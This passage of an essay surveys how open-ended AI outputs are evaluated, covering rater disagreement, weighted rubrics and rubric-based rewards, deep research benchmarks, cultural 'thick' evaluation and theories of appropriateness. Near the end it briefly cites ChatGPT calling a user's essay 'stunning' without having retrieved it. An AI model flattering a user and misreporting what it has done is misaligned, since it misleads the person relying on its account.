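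Datasets of this kind often have about three judges per item, which is too few to tell a near-consensus from an even split. If 80% of people prefer one answer, three people picked at random will split two to one 48% of the time. With 25 judges, an 80% majority and an even split usually look different.

The 25 judges often disagreed. Jiang and colleagues measured this with Shannon entropy, which is zero when everyone picks the same option and highest when choices are spread evenly across all the options. Most of the paired comparisons fell toward the high end. For some pairs, similar numbers of judges chose each option, from a strong preference for the first answer to a strong preference for the second.

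Jiang and colleagues also point out that answers which divide people can have similar average ratings, and they take this to mean that several answers can be equally good. That may be true of some answers, but an average can't show it. An answer averages three if all 25 people give it a three, but also if 12 give it a one, 12 give it a five and one gives it a three. In the first case everyone finds the answer middling, while in the second nearly half love it and nearly half dislike it. That difference would matter to a user who asked for a wedding toast.

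Jiang and colleagues also used the dataset to test automatic scoring. They compared the average human ratings with scores from judge models and from reward models, which developers train to predict what people prefer. They also tested a cruder measure, how predictable each answer was to a language model. All of these tracked human ratings less well when the answers were of similar quality or when the human judges disagreed.

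Part of that drop probably occurs because any imperfect score ranks answers less reliably when their ratings are close together. A thermometer that is sometimes off by two degrees will rank January and July correctly, but it can misrank two days in the same week. The average rating is also less certain when the individual ratings are spread out. The result therefore doesn't show that judge models are especially bad at judging contested answers. It does show that their scores are least informative when people are choosing between two decent drafts, which is when they might most want help.

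*Artificial Hivemind* makes a separate claim, that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. In its main example, 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, and their answers seemed to form two clusters, one around rivers and one around weavers. In September, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) disputed the evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. They put almost the same request to 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, and many other comparisons appeared less often, including a sculptor and a pickpocket.

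Schaeffer and colleagues also questioned how Jiang and colleagues had measured similarity. Two answers to the same request tend to resemble each other even when they express different ideas, because they share a subject and a format. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs passed the level of similarity that the original paper had treated as a sign of convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues still found more similarity than a shared subject and format would explain, and they left open whether models' answers are unusually alike.

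The dispute affects how to read the 31,250 human judgments, although the reanalysis doesn't examine them. If two answers both compare time to a river and differ only in a few adjectives, people may split evenly because the answers are nearly the same. An even split is more likely to reflect people's tastes when one answer compares time to a river and the other to a pickpocket.

### What the judges were asked

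People usually agree more about whether a text has some feature than about how good it is. In the studies that Spangher and colleagues list, three coders who watched television comedy agreed closely on which scenes contained parody, scoring 0.82 on a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa. When people rated how funny 10,000 short texts were, with 20 raters per text, the score on the same measure was 0.12. Three comedians who rated the originality of 240 jokes had a kappa of 0.19. Their expertise didn't help much, perhaps because nobody had given them a definition of originality, whereas the coders had been trained to apply fixed definitions.

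Academic reviewers agree with each other no more than the comedians do. Across 48 studies of how experts judge the same manuscript, the average kappa was 0.17. Such low agreement gives a rejected author some reason to try another journal, but it doesn't mean that all manuscripts are equally good.

Results for fiction follow the pattern less neatly. In a 2024 set of creative-writing tests, experts such as writing professors and literary agents decided whether 48 stories passed or failed on 14 points of craft. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) reports that a quarter of the stories came from *The New Yorker* and the rest from language models, and that three experts judged each one. According to Spangher and colleagues, kappa was 0.66 for the handling of theme, 0.48 for the ending, 0.44 for the characters' voices, 0.33 for setting, and 0.27 for both coherence and exposition.

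One might expect the reverse, since coherence seems closer to a matter of fact than good handling of a theme. Perhaps nearly all the stories were coherent, so a few disagreements lowered kappa, as with the two editors. Or perhaps "coherent" was the vaguer word, and one expert might fail a story for a plot contradiction while another might fail it for a change of tone.

Vague questions are probably a problem in other studies too. *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (Aleman Manzanarez, de la Cruz Arana and colleagues, 2025) presents a questionnaire for judging very short stories in Spanish. Five literary scholars used it on six stories by human authors. Their answers had a reliability of 0.87 on whether a story allowed interpretations beyond the literal one, but −0.72 on whether they would give it as a present. The reliability of a single judge's ratings can't be that low on a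 panel of five, so these figures almost certainly measure the reliability of the panel's average ratings.

Aleman Manzanarez and colleagues suggest ambiguous wording as one cause of the low figure. That seems right, because a scholar might give a story to a colleague but not to a nephew. Two of the five scholars also thought some criteria were unclear.

Sixteen members of a reading club rated six AI-written stories with the same questionnaire, and their credibility ratings had a reliability of 0.97. But three of the stories came from a small, old model and averaged about two out of five for credibility, while the other three came from ChatGPT and averaged about four. Readers can easily agree when texts differ that much. Agreement depends on which texts the researchers choose as well as on the judges, so the same readers would have looked less reliable if all six stories had come from ChatGPT.

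In *CLIN*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) had five graduate students rate 200 Persian literary texts, many of them a single sentence, on a scale from one to three. The reliability of the five students' average rating ranged from 0.40 for originality to 0.56 for elaboration (the use of concrete detail). This implies a reliability of only about 0.12 to 0.20 for a single student, even though the five had met beforehand to agree on the criteria.

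Taste can't easily explain all of this disagreement. One criterion, which Modarres and colleagues call fluency, is almost a count: a sentence scores one point per idea, up to three. The average still had a reliability of only 0.49. The students presumably had no personal preferences about how many ideas a sentence contains. More likely, they divided the sentences into ideas differently, and a few worked examples might have brought their scores closer together.

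*Selective Reception* (Miller, Baumgarten and colleagues, 2026) had experts judge a different sort of claim, about how the writers of medieval commentaries connected ideas. These writers were trying to explain the mystical teachings that Nachmanides, a thirteenth-century Spanish rabbi, hinted at in his commentary on the Bible. A language model listed the connections each writer made, and two scholars of the tradition separately judged whether 147 of them were correct. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.18.

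Miller and colleagues consider this "a property of the material", not a failure by the scholars. Whether a writer identifies a divine attribute with a divine power, or only associates the two, is a matter of interpretation. The pattern of errors supports this view. The scholars rejected 44% of the connections that the model had labeled "symbolizes", but only 12% of those with the looser label "associated with". But two people are too few to show how scholars in general would divide, and clearer definitions of the labels might have helped here too.

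The figure of 0.18 may also exaggerate the disagreement. Miller and colleagues had two judge models check 473 connections, and the models' kappa was 0.36. A variant of kappa that does not adjust for how common each verdict is was 0.81 for the same data, which implies that the models agreed on about 90% of the connections, although they agreed far less about which ones were wrong.

Experts can disagree even when there may well be a right answer. Spangher and colleagues' list includes a 2013 study in which 109 mathematicians split over whether one proof was valid. Some may have overlooked a gap, and others may have seen it and thought it too small to matter. If they had gone through the proof together, they could at least have found the step they disagreed about. Two experts who disagree about whether a story is coherent could do the same by asking each other which sentence they based their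 judgment on.

### Shared and private taste

If disagreement comes from taste rather than carelessness, each person's choices should follow a pattern. Marco and colleagues looked for such patterns in five existing sets of ratings, covering 101 readers and 1,471 stories. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and how its emotions rise and fall. They then trained a separate program for each reader to predict which of two stories that reader had rated higher, and recorded which features each program relied on most.

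The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly people without literary training, cared most about ease of reading and richness of language. The other, mostly experts, cared more about how the themes developed, how varied the rhetoric was and how the emotions unfolded. This is some evidence that readers have different standards, since we would not expect random choices to divide readers by expertise.

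However, the experts and the untrained readers judged different stories. Critics and writers supplied the ratings in two of the five sets, literature students in one, and business students and online workers in the other two. The sets also used different questions and scales. The division between the two groups of readers may therefore partly reflect their different assignments. The study by Chakrabarty and colleagues doesn't have this problem, because both of its groups judged the same pairs.

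Research on pictures has gone further in separating taste from error. In *Once More: Is Beauty in the Eye of the Beholder?* (2006), the psychologist Johannes Hönekopp had people rate the attractiveness of the same faces more than once. He counted differences between a person's ratings of the same face as error. He divided the remaining variation into shared taste, which the raters had in common, and private taste, which was consistent in one person but different from other people's.

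Earlier researchers had reported very high reliabilities for ratings of facial attractiveness and concluded that people largely share a standard of beauty. Hönekopp pointed out that these were reliabilities of averages, which are high for any large panel whose members agree even slightly. In his own experiments, private taste mattered about as much as shared taste.

People appear to disagree more about art than about faces. Leder, Goller, Rigotti and Forster (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, used Hönekopp's method with 95 women, who each rated 100 faces and 100 abstract artworks. Private taste accounted for about 40% of the repeatable differences in ratings for faces and about 75% for the artworks. Abstract art may be an extreme case, because it contains nothing for viewers to recognize.

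Edward Vessel and Nava Rubin had found a similar contrast in *Beauty and the Beholder* (2010), where people agreed much more about photographs of real scenes than about abstract images. Vessel and other colleagues later compared more kinds of picture in *Stronger Shared Taste for Natural Aesthetic Domains Than for Artifacts of Human Culture* (2018), and found that people's tastes were more alike for faces and landscapes than for buildings and works of art. One explanation is that a landscape means much the same to most people, while a building or a painting reminds each of them of different things.

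Private taste is not necessarily inborn. In *Individual Aesthetic Preferences for Faces Are Shaped Mostly by Environments, Not Genes* (2015), Laura Germine and colleagues compared more than 700 pairs of twins and found that differences in which faces people find attractive come mostly from their environments. If experience shapes even our taste in faces, it can probably shape our taste in prose too, which fits the gap between trained and general readers.

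A personal taste can be a good reason for a verdict even if nobody else shares it. Someone who prefers the same abstract print every time they are asked isn't guessing, and other people's ratings wouldn't help them choose a print for their own kitchen. Someone choosing a print for a hospital corridor has to consider hundreds of other people, most of whom will have a different favorite, so they might do better with a landscape, which more of those people would probably like.

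## Writing the standard down as a rubric

Two people choosing a print for a hospital corridor could write down what it has to do, such as calm visitors, suggest nothing about illness and be visible from a wheelchair. They would probably agree on a print more often using this list than if they were asked which print was better. Developers of AI systems handle open-ended requests in much the same way, by writing a rubric, which is a list of criteria, often weighted. A person or a judge model then checks the output against each criterion.

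The rubric still depends on interpretive assumptions, but other people can now read and dispute them. As with Nora and Sam's poems, people who would have chosen a different standard can still agree on whether an output meets this one.

### Scoring a short essay

Suppose a student asks a model to explain, in about fifty words, how the last stanza of Wordsworth's "A slumber did my spirit seal" presents the girl's death, and the model returns this:

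> The last stanza offers comfort. The girl has "no motion" and "no force", yet the turning earth carries her around each day "with rocks, and stones, and trees". Wordsworth ends on trees, which are alive, so she seems to have joined the life of nature. The speaker's grief has given way to calm.

A teacher who accepts both Brooks's reading of horror and Bateson's of consolation can still mark this essay, because the criteria don't have to require a particular conclusion. The weights below come from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which assigns 1.0 to an essential criterion, 0.7 to an important one, 0.3 to an optional one and 0.9 to avoiding a pitfall.

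| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for one reading of the stanza | 1.0 | Yes |
| Cites at least two details from the stanza | 1.0 | Yes |
| Avoids misquoting the poem | 0.9 | Yes |
| Explains why the girl neither hears nor sees | 0.7 | No |
| Acknowledges a rival reading | 0.7 | No |
| Has no more than 60 words | 0.3 | Yes |

The score is the weight of the criteria that the essay meets, divided by the total weight:

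score = Σ*ⱼ* *wⱼ* *cⱼ* / Σ*ⱼ* *wⱼ*

Here *wⱼ* is the weight of criterion *j*, and *cⱼ* is 1 if the essay meets it and 0 if not. The essay scores 3.2 / 4.6, or about 0.70.

Suppose another essay sets out both readings but never chooses between them, and meets every other criterion. It scores 3.6 / 4.6, or about 0.78, which is more than the original essay. A teacher who thinks choosing a reading is the point of the exercise might double the weight of the first criterion, and the original essay would then win by 0.75 to 0.64. Two teachers could therefore agree on every yes and no in the table and still rank the essays differently.

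They might also disagree about a yes-or-no item, such as whether a sentence explains the girl's deafness or only mentions it. An essay with a new observation about the stanza would get no credit for it, because the teacher could not have listed it in advance.

### Rubrics as training rewards

Developers also use rubric scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning works especially well in mathematics and programming, where software can check each answer and reward the correct ones. Gunjal and colleagues point out that such a reward is a special case of the weighted sum, in which the only criterion is whether the answer is correct. Their method uses the same formula for questions with many criteria.

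The researchers took about 20,000 questions each in medicine and science. For each question, a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria using a reference answer. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, then produced 16 answers, a judge model scored them against the criteria, and training favored the higher-scoring ones. For comparison, the researchers trained models on a judge's plain rating from one to ten. The best rubric method achieved a relative improvement over this baseline of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

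We might expect a model trained to satisfy rubrics to do well on a test that uses rubrics. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence that the training improved the answers themselves, because that test has a plain answer key.

Generic criteria, such as "response is concise", worked less well than criteria written for each question. The best method also replaced the weighted sum with a single overall mark, which the judge model gave after receiving the whole rubric. Gunjal and colleagues found this more effective than fixed weights but harder to interpret. If the Wordsworth essay were marked this way, nobody could tell how much the missing rival reading had lowered its mark.

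The criteria depended heavily on the reference answers. In a smaller experiment on HealthBench, models scored 35.9% when trained with criteria based on reference answers, and 32.0% when the language model wrote the criteria without seeing those answers. Models trained with criteria written by people scored 34.8%. So although a rubric allows for many good answers, much of its content may come from one answer that somebody had already approved.

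The standard can also come from people's preferences. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a model that learned to write criteria for each request. Using its criteria as a training reward produced better reports than using criteria written by GPT-5 or a single list that people wrote for all reports. This doesn't show that the model writes better criteria than a person would for the same request, because the people didn't write criteria for individual requests.

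Rubrics can also help where an answer key exists. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes training on mathematics in which rubrics penalize spurious steps that a check of the final answer would miss.

### Who decides what a good report contains

Deep research systems search the web and write long reports with citations. Several benchmarks score these reports with rubrics, but the benchmarks differ in who decided what a good report contains.

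*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 101 requests, on subjects from history to consumer products, and 2,593 criteria. One person drafted each request and its criteria, another helped revise them, and a third made the final changes. Sharma and colleagues call these people experts, meaning people with a strong background in science or technology who are skilled at designing tests. These experts chose subjects they knew, but their criteria for a history question may differ from those a historian would have written.

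The weights run from −5 to 5, so a report can lose points for a serious error. If it earns 12 of 20 possible points and makes an error weighted −4, it scores (12 − 4) / 20, or 0.40. A partly met criterion earns half its weight.

Some criteria cover things the request doesn't mention but a well-informed person would expect. For example, an explanation of a medical treatment should include side effects or costs. This is an interpretive assumption about the reader, and a good one for most patients, though a biology student might only want to know how the treatment works. In the 2025 tests, 45% to 50% of the systems' failures were failures to meet such implicit requirements or to synthesize information.

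Judge models agreed fairly well with human graders when each criterion allowed only a yes or a no, scoring 0.72 to 0.76 on a measure where 1 is perfect. When half credit was possible, agreement fell to 0.53 to 0.57. Adding short examples to the criteria helped a little. But when Sharma and colleagues had a language model expand the criteria, agreement on one system's reports fell from 0.76 to 0.56. They suspect the added wording changed what the criteria meant.

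In *DeepResearch Bench II*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) took their standard from articles that experts had published. They turned facts and inferences from these articles into 9,430 yes-or-no criteria for 132 tasks, and experts spent more than 400 hours reviewing the criteria. A system has to find the same material without relying on the original article.

Drawing the criteria from an expert's article gives them more authority, but it also makes one author's selection the standard. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes a system-written report on portfolio management that failed some criteria because it left out the economist Treynor and CPPI, a technique for limiting losses. Another expert might have left them out too. A report also gets no credit for including an important theory that the original article overlooked.

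*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) generated 44,102 criteria automatically from the way topics are related in Wikipedia, or about 306 for each task. The best of 16 systems reached 57.04% coverage. So many criteria can show in detail which topics a report missed, but their number doesn't make Wikipedia's selection of topics a better standard.

Scores on the two older benchmarks have risen. The best system met 67.7% of Sharma and colleagues' weighted criteria in 2025. In September 2026, the LongCat team reported 79.8% for its own system, 74.2% for ChatGPT's, 72.9% for Claude's and 64.9% for Gemini's, which ran on one of Google's faster, lighter models. Li and colleagues found in January 2026 that the strongest systems met fewer than half of their criteria. LongCat's system reached 51.4% in September, and Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II* leaderboard, which uses a version with 130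 tasks, lists a top score of 56.1%.

### Close reading as multiple choice

Close reading is the detailed analysis of how a passage's language creates its meaning. In *KRISTEVA*, Sui, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) built a test of close reading with an answer key, although they hold that literary works have no objectively correct interpretations, only more and less reasonable ones.

The 1,331 multiple-choice questions are based on 49 exam essays from one introductory university course, excluding any that the instructor had graded below 80%. A language model extracted observations and arguments from the remaining essays, and these became the right answers. For seven of the eleven kinds of question, another model, o1-preview, wrote three less convincing alternatives.

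A pluralist could accept this design, because the right answer only has to be better than the other three. A question about why Wordsworth ends on "trees" could offer one sensible explanation and three poor ones without implying that the sensible one is the only one possible. But the answer key depends on one instructor's grades, the ideas of mostly first-year students, and what a model treated as less convincing. When three doctoral students took parts of the test, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 to 0.64 on a chance-corrected measure), and it was lower between students from different departments.

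The models scored between 49.7% and 69.7%, compared with about 25% for guessing. The three doctoral students scored 61.5%, 65.4% and 74.7%. Sui and colleagues report that people beat the models on ten of the eleven kinds of question, but this compares the best person on each kind with the best model. The students' average of 65.6% was below the top model's score. The strongest models tested date from 2024, so these results don't show how current models would do.

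Sui and colleagues also warn that wrong answers written by a model may be easy for other models to spot. Their results fit this concern. The best model scored at least 67.5% on each of the seven kinds of question whose wrong answers came from o1-preview, and at most 62.3% on each of the other four. But those four, which ask for tasks such as ranking features by importance, may simply have been harder, since the doctoral students also did worse on them.

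### Qualities that models can't pass on

A criterion is useful only if the judge understands it as its author did. Spangher and colleagues tested which criteria one language model can convey to another. One model follows an instruction, such as to mark jokes that end with a surprise, and labels a set of texts "yes" or "no". A second model is given the texts and labels, but not the instruction, and writes an instruction that would explain the labels. The first model then applies both instructions to new texts. If the two sets of labels match closely, the first model has conveyed the criterion to the second.

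The researchers searched for the best wording of each instruction, so that a clumsy one would not make a concept look impossible to express. They repeated the test with pairs of models from a group of 14 and estimated how the results would change as models became more capable. As a benchmark for success, they used mechanical rules, such as whether a text contains a question mark. They sorted 1,270 concepts from eight domains, including humor, creative writing and peer review, into three classes:

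- 321 concepts already get through about as well as the mechanical rules. Many are local patterns, such as the setup and punchline of a joke.
- 884 do not yet get through as well, but results improve with more capable models. Many concern a whole text, such as whether a story's invented world follows its own rules.
- 65 level off below the benchmark. Many depend on who wrote a text and for whom, such as comic voice or a community's in-jokes.

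Giving the receiving model 90 labeled texts instead of 30 did not help with the 65 concepts, which stayed below the benchmark even with GPT-5.6, a much stronger model than the original 14. The forecast for the 884 concepts is less certain, because a concept that is still improving could level off later. The boundaries between classes are also rough, since resampling the data gave the same class less than 60% of the time for 163 of the 1,270 concepts.

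People often agree about the concepts that models can't convey. Spangher and colleagues found studies of human agreement for 37 of the 65 concepts, and people agreed moderately or well on 28 of those 37 (76%). For example, trained annotators largely agreed about whom a dark-humor meme targets (kappa 0.72). The 76% excludes the remaining 28 concepts, for which the researchers found no study.

The comparison between people and models is loose. Annotators usually work from a shared definition, while the receiving model had to infer the rule from examples, which people might also find hard. But the largest models also agreed with one another least on these 65 concepts, which suggests that the test's design is not the only source of the difficulty.

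Suppose a developer's rubric for comic monologues includes "has a distinctive comic voice". Two comedians might apply this criterion in much the same way, but a judge model's score may depend on something else, such as the number of jokes. If the developer therefore removes the criterion, a model trained on the rubric will get no reward for voice. In either case, a monologue could score 95% without having a distinctive voice.

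People can disagree about a criterion that models convey easily. Studies had measured human agreement on 679 of the concepts in the other two classes, and agreement was poor on 53% of those, including whether writing is balanced and free from bias (kappa 0.21). Two models could share a precise rule for detecting bias while readers still disagreed about whether it was the right rule. The test can't settle that disagreement, because any rule the receiving model can recover earns credit, even a wrong one.

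### What a passed check establishes

Even when a judge applies every criterion correctly, a good score supports only a limited conclusion. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (Jing, 2026) uses the term "evaluation contract" for what evaluators fix before scoring: the materials, the task, the criteria, the conclusions a result can support, and the conditions for failure. Jing accepts that evaluators have to fix these things to compare results. The danger comes when someone uses a result to support a larger claim than its contract allows.

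Jing's main example is a historical report in which every citation is genuine and the facts, coverage and structure have passed their checks. However, its central claim about causes only repeats another scholar's generalization. The report doesn't address contrary evidence in the primary sources or explain why the generalization applies to this case.

Suppose the report attributes a 1795 riot in a port town to the price of bread, because a respected historian says that bread prices caused most riots of the period. If the town's court records show that the rioters were protesting against the navy's press gangs, the report is probably wrong, even though someone checking each citation would find no errors.

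Jing calls it "standing substitution" when people treat a limited pass as proof that an interpretation is established. It requires all five of these conditions:

1. The output really did pass the original check.
2. Someone later makes a stronger claim.
3. That claim relies mainly on the original pass.
4. Nobody has added the evidence or argument that the stronger claim needs.
5. The limits of the original check no longer restrain the claim.

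A local museum would meet all five if it put up a panel calling bread prices the established cause of the riot, on the grounds that the report had passed a fact-check. If a historian first checked the court records and showed that bread prices still mattered most, the museum would have better grounds for the panel. If the report's citations were fake, the problem would be an ordinary error, because the report should have failed the fact-check.

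Adding a criterion such as "tests its main causal claim against primary sources" would be sensible and would catch this report. A judge would still have to know the court records well enough to tell whether the report had dealt with them fairly, and a new document could turn up after the rubric was finished. Jing compares this to software testing, where a program can pass every test even though its developers misunderstood what it was supposed to do.

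Jing offers a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how often people make this mistake. It is plausible that limits are left out as results pass from technical reports into publicity, but Jing leaves this as a hypothesis for others to test.

### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

In *The Missing Quadrant in Responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. One reason to expect this is that software can check millions of solutions to programming problems during training, while an essay needs someone to write criteria and a judge to apply them.

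The scores for long reports give the claim mixed support. On Li and colleagues' benchmark, scores seem to have risen slowly during 2026, from just under half of the criteria to between 51% and 56%, but the change is uncertain because the judge models and versions of the test differed. On Sharma and colleagues' benchmark, the best score rose by 12 percentage points in about ten months.

Part of that rise came from organizing the work differently. LongCat's previous model scored 60.3% when it searched and then wrote a report directly, and 71.9% in a system where separate agents planned, researched and edited the sections. A newer model raised this to 79.8%. Sharma and colleagues now seem to have overreached in taking the failures of 2025 as a sign of fundamental limits in how such systems represent complex information. They took low marks on one test as evidence of a general incapacity, which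 resembles Jing's mistake in reverse.

The breakdown of scores also complicates the idea of a chasm. LongCat's system passed 46.4% of Li and colleagues' criteria for recalling information, 60.7% of those for analysis and 83.1% of those for presentation. The systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had the same order of strengths. Recall scores were lower than analysis scores even though it is easier to check whether a report contains a fact than whether its analysis is good. The writer of a report has to guess which facts the expert considered important, sometimes with little indication from the request.

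None of this tests the claim directly, which would require following the same systems on both kinds of task over the same period. Even then, ten points on a mathematics test may not represent the same progress as ten points on a rubric. Rubrics also make open-ended tasks partly verifiable, so models may improve mainly on the qualities that someone managed to write down. To look for a remaining gap, researchers could pair reports by models with reports by human experts that got the same rubric score, and ask specialists which they prefer without telling them who wrote each one. If the specialists consistently chose the experts' reports, the rubric would be missing something that matters to them.

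## What evaluation can rest on when answers do not converge

If specialists consistently preferred one of two reports with the same rubric score, the rubric's designers could add the missing criterion. But this would work only if the specialists could identify that criterion and agreed that meeting it made a report better. Some researchers have therefore looked for ways to evaluate outputs without requiring everyone to accept one list of criteria.

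Kommers and colleagues hold that meaning is situated, plural and ambiguous. They propose that benchmarks should be iterative, include people, and measure cultural context as well as model output.

An iterative benchmark evaluates a model over several exchanges. A curator given the museum label on Warhol would probably ask for changes, such as a correction to "silkscreened" or a note on who thinks the work criticizes consumer culture. The second draft might show the model's usefulness better than the first. Kommers and colleagues cite two partial examples. MT-Bench-101 tests chatbots on more than a dozen tasks within a conversation. In a study of how human-like chatbots seem, behavior such as relationship building emerged only after several turns.

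Including people in an evaluation means studying how they use a model. Someone who relies too heavily on a chatbot's advice may be harmed even if each answer looks fine by itself. Kommers and colleagues cite work on detecting such harms by evaluating systems in use. They also cite CulturalFrames, a benchmark with more than 10,000 human annotations on whether generated images meet cultural expectations.

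Some work on evaluation considers cultural context. VideoNorms contrasts Chinese and American norms for judging generated videos, and one dataset sorts people's safety ratings of generated images by the raters' backgrounds. The HELM framework measures more than accuracy.

These principles describe how to collect judgments but not what to conclude from them. If Chinese and American viewers rate the same video differently, a benchmark that reports both ratings captures the cultural difference, but the developer still has to decide whether to change the model.

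### Pictures of one's own country

In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked people in South Asia to judge generated images of their own cultures. They distinguish thin evaluation, which checks what an image visibly contains, from thick evaluation, which also covers what the image means to the people it depicts or serves. The terms adapt Geertz's distinction between thin and thick description, which he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle.

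The study had 37 participants, 11 each in Pakistan and Sri Lanka and 15 in India. Each wrote prompts that combined an identity with a place or event they knew, such as Punjabi women outside the Wazir Khan Mosque in Lahore. A researcher generated the images, and the participants commented individually on whether the images were good representations. The researchers deliberately left "good" and "representation" undefined. Participants then discussed the images in workshops of about four hours.

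Qadri and colleagues sorted the participants' comments into five dimensions:

- Incorrectness is a mismatch with a particular real thing. Sri Lankan participants could not get a correct picture of the Lotus Tower, the country's tallest structure.
- Missingness is the absence of things people expect. One participant noticed that no image of Sri Lanka showed a beach, although it is an island.
- Specificity is whether details belong to the right subculture. An Indian participant thought the saris in some images looked northern, and said that Marathi saris were a little different.
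- Coherence is whether the parts of a scene belong together. One image showed people boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship, where a participant said nobody would do that.
- Connotation is what an image suggests. Many Pakistani men have beards, but participants objected that giving every man a beard evoked a Western stereotype.

Incorrectness is the only dimension that evaluators can judge much as they would by comparing an output with a reference answer, since they can check an image of the Lotus Tower against a photograph. Judging the other dimensions requires knowledge that participants often found hard to put into words. Some could only say that an image had "a vibe", which would be of little use in a rubric.

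The comments were also more useful than a score. One participant gave two out of five to a picture of a Sri Lankan festival in which the family members' clothes seemed to come from different cultures. Another noticed that the lanterns looked Chinese. A developer who saw only the score would not know about the clothes or the lanterns.

Participants disagreed about images of Pakistani women in traditional clothes. Some thought the images made the country look old-fashioned. One participant defended the images, saying they should represent the culture and not "a small minority of women". Another replied that every picture showed the same culture and that one in four could show a woman from "a modern society".

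Part of this dispute is about the set of pictures as a whole. The participant who asked for one modern woman in four was willing to accept traditional dress in the other three. So each picture may be acceptable even if the four together are one-sided, and averaging their separate scores would miss this. The rest of the dispute is about what pictures of a country are for. In the same workshop, someone pointed out that ambassadors would want the best images of Pakistan, "but we want to have stray cats and [electricity] poles".

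This raises the question of who can speak for a community. In the Pakistani workshop, one participant described how people in Skardu celebrate Nauroz with ten days of festivities and egg-breaking contests, while another had never heard of it in Lahore or Karachi. A Kashmiri participant said that the women in hijabs a model had added for diversity only reproduced the majority where she came from. The researchers recruited through local partners who looked for people from different social groups, and they don't claim that the findings apply elsewhere.

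Thirty-seven people can still find mistakes that outsiders would miss. Only one person needs to point out that nobody goes boating at a gurdwara, and others can then confirm it. But a workshop can't show how many Pakistanis would mind the beards. That would take a survey of a much larger sample, and researchers could use the workshop to decide what to ask.

### What a community would approve of

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) use a community's approval as the standard. They define a sanction as any word or act that conveys social approval or disapproval. Among strangers, behavior is normative if people conventionally encourage it or discourage its opposite. The same joke can therefore be appropriate from a comedy-writing assistant but inappropriate from an assistant for kindergarten teachers.

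Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit ones, such as how close to stand in a conversation. People notice when an implicit norm is broken even though they have no agreed wording for the norm. This would explain why participants in the South Asian workshops could tell that an image was wrong before they could say why.

The theory also implies that developers shouldn't look for a single standard for every use. Leibo and colleagues argue that a model built to satisfy every audience would satisfy none, and they prefer many systems that communities can customize. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) develops this idea by describing failures as behavior that doesn't suit its context, rather than as departures from universal human values. It also proposes that systems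 keep learning norms from people's approval and disapproval.

If half of a country's viewers approve of an image and half object, there may be no settled norm, or shared pattern of sanctioning, to appeal to. Leibo and colleagues expect this. They think societies hold together despite deep disagreements because they have ways of managing conflict, such as courts and legislatures. An editor or a vote can likewise settle which picture to print. People who wanted the other picture don't have to admit that they were wrong, but they need a reason to keep taking part.

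Community approval is a poor guide when it conflicts with fact. In the example of the 1795 riot, the townspeople might love a museum panel attributing the riot to the price of bread, but the panel is false if the rioters were protesting against press gangs. The theory could explain why visitors like the panel without implying that the panel is true.

Appropriate behavior is also not always good, as Leibo and colleagues acknowledge. They note that people once considered slavery appropriate, and they cite research showing that women are more likely than men to volunteer for, and be asked to do, necessary but unrewarding work. A model that learned only what a community approved of would also learn that community's injustices.

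A later paper, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026), extends the account to epistemic norms, which are a community's standards for reasoning and justification. It treats being rational as following these standards, which differ between cultures and disciplines. This would explain why some academic fields prefer logical arguments and others prefer narratives. It is a plausible account of what persuades people, but historians could follow every standard of their profession and still be wrong about the riot, because the decisive letter might not have been found.

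Feedback from users has a related weakness, because people can judge an answer only by what they know. Amanda Guinzburg might have rewarded ChatGPT for calling her essay "stunning" if she hadn't discovered that it had never retrieved the text. Approval is better evidence when users could check the facts.

If a norm is explicit, researchers can still use a reference answer. *NORMCRAFT* (2026) includes a rubric that scores a generated statement of a cultural norm from 0 to 4 against a reference statement, regardless of wording or style. A statement that keeps the meaning and the important qualifications gets a 4, and one that misses or changes an important exception gets a 2. The rubric can test, for example, whether a model correctly states that guests should remove their shoes except in certain rooms. It works less well for implicit norms, which have no standard wording. Somebody also has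 to decide whose statement of the norm is the reference.

### Keeping the disagreement in the score

Many evaluators combine several people's judgments by majority vote. If six out of ten teachers think a museum label is too hard for eight-year-olds, the majority verdict is "too hard", the same as if all ten thought so. One alternative is to keep the shares, 60% and 40%, and test whether a judge model can predict them.

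*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, distinguishes three aims for a model, using the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. The model could set out the main positions people hold. It could argue faithfully from one of them, such as the view that access for people with limited mobility comes first. Or it could give each answer as often as people do, for example 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. A model that succeeds at one of these aims may fail at the others. A student preparing for a debate needs the positions and the arguments, and may not care how popular they are.

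Anyone who reports such shares also has to say whose they are. Wu and Bodhwani give an invented example with two groups of equal size. In one group 80% of people choose answer A, and in the other 20% do. A model gets the groups backwards and predicts 20% for the first and 80% for the second. The error for each group is the total variation distance between people's shares *p* and the model's shares *q*,

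distance = ½ Σ |*p* − *q*|,

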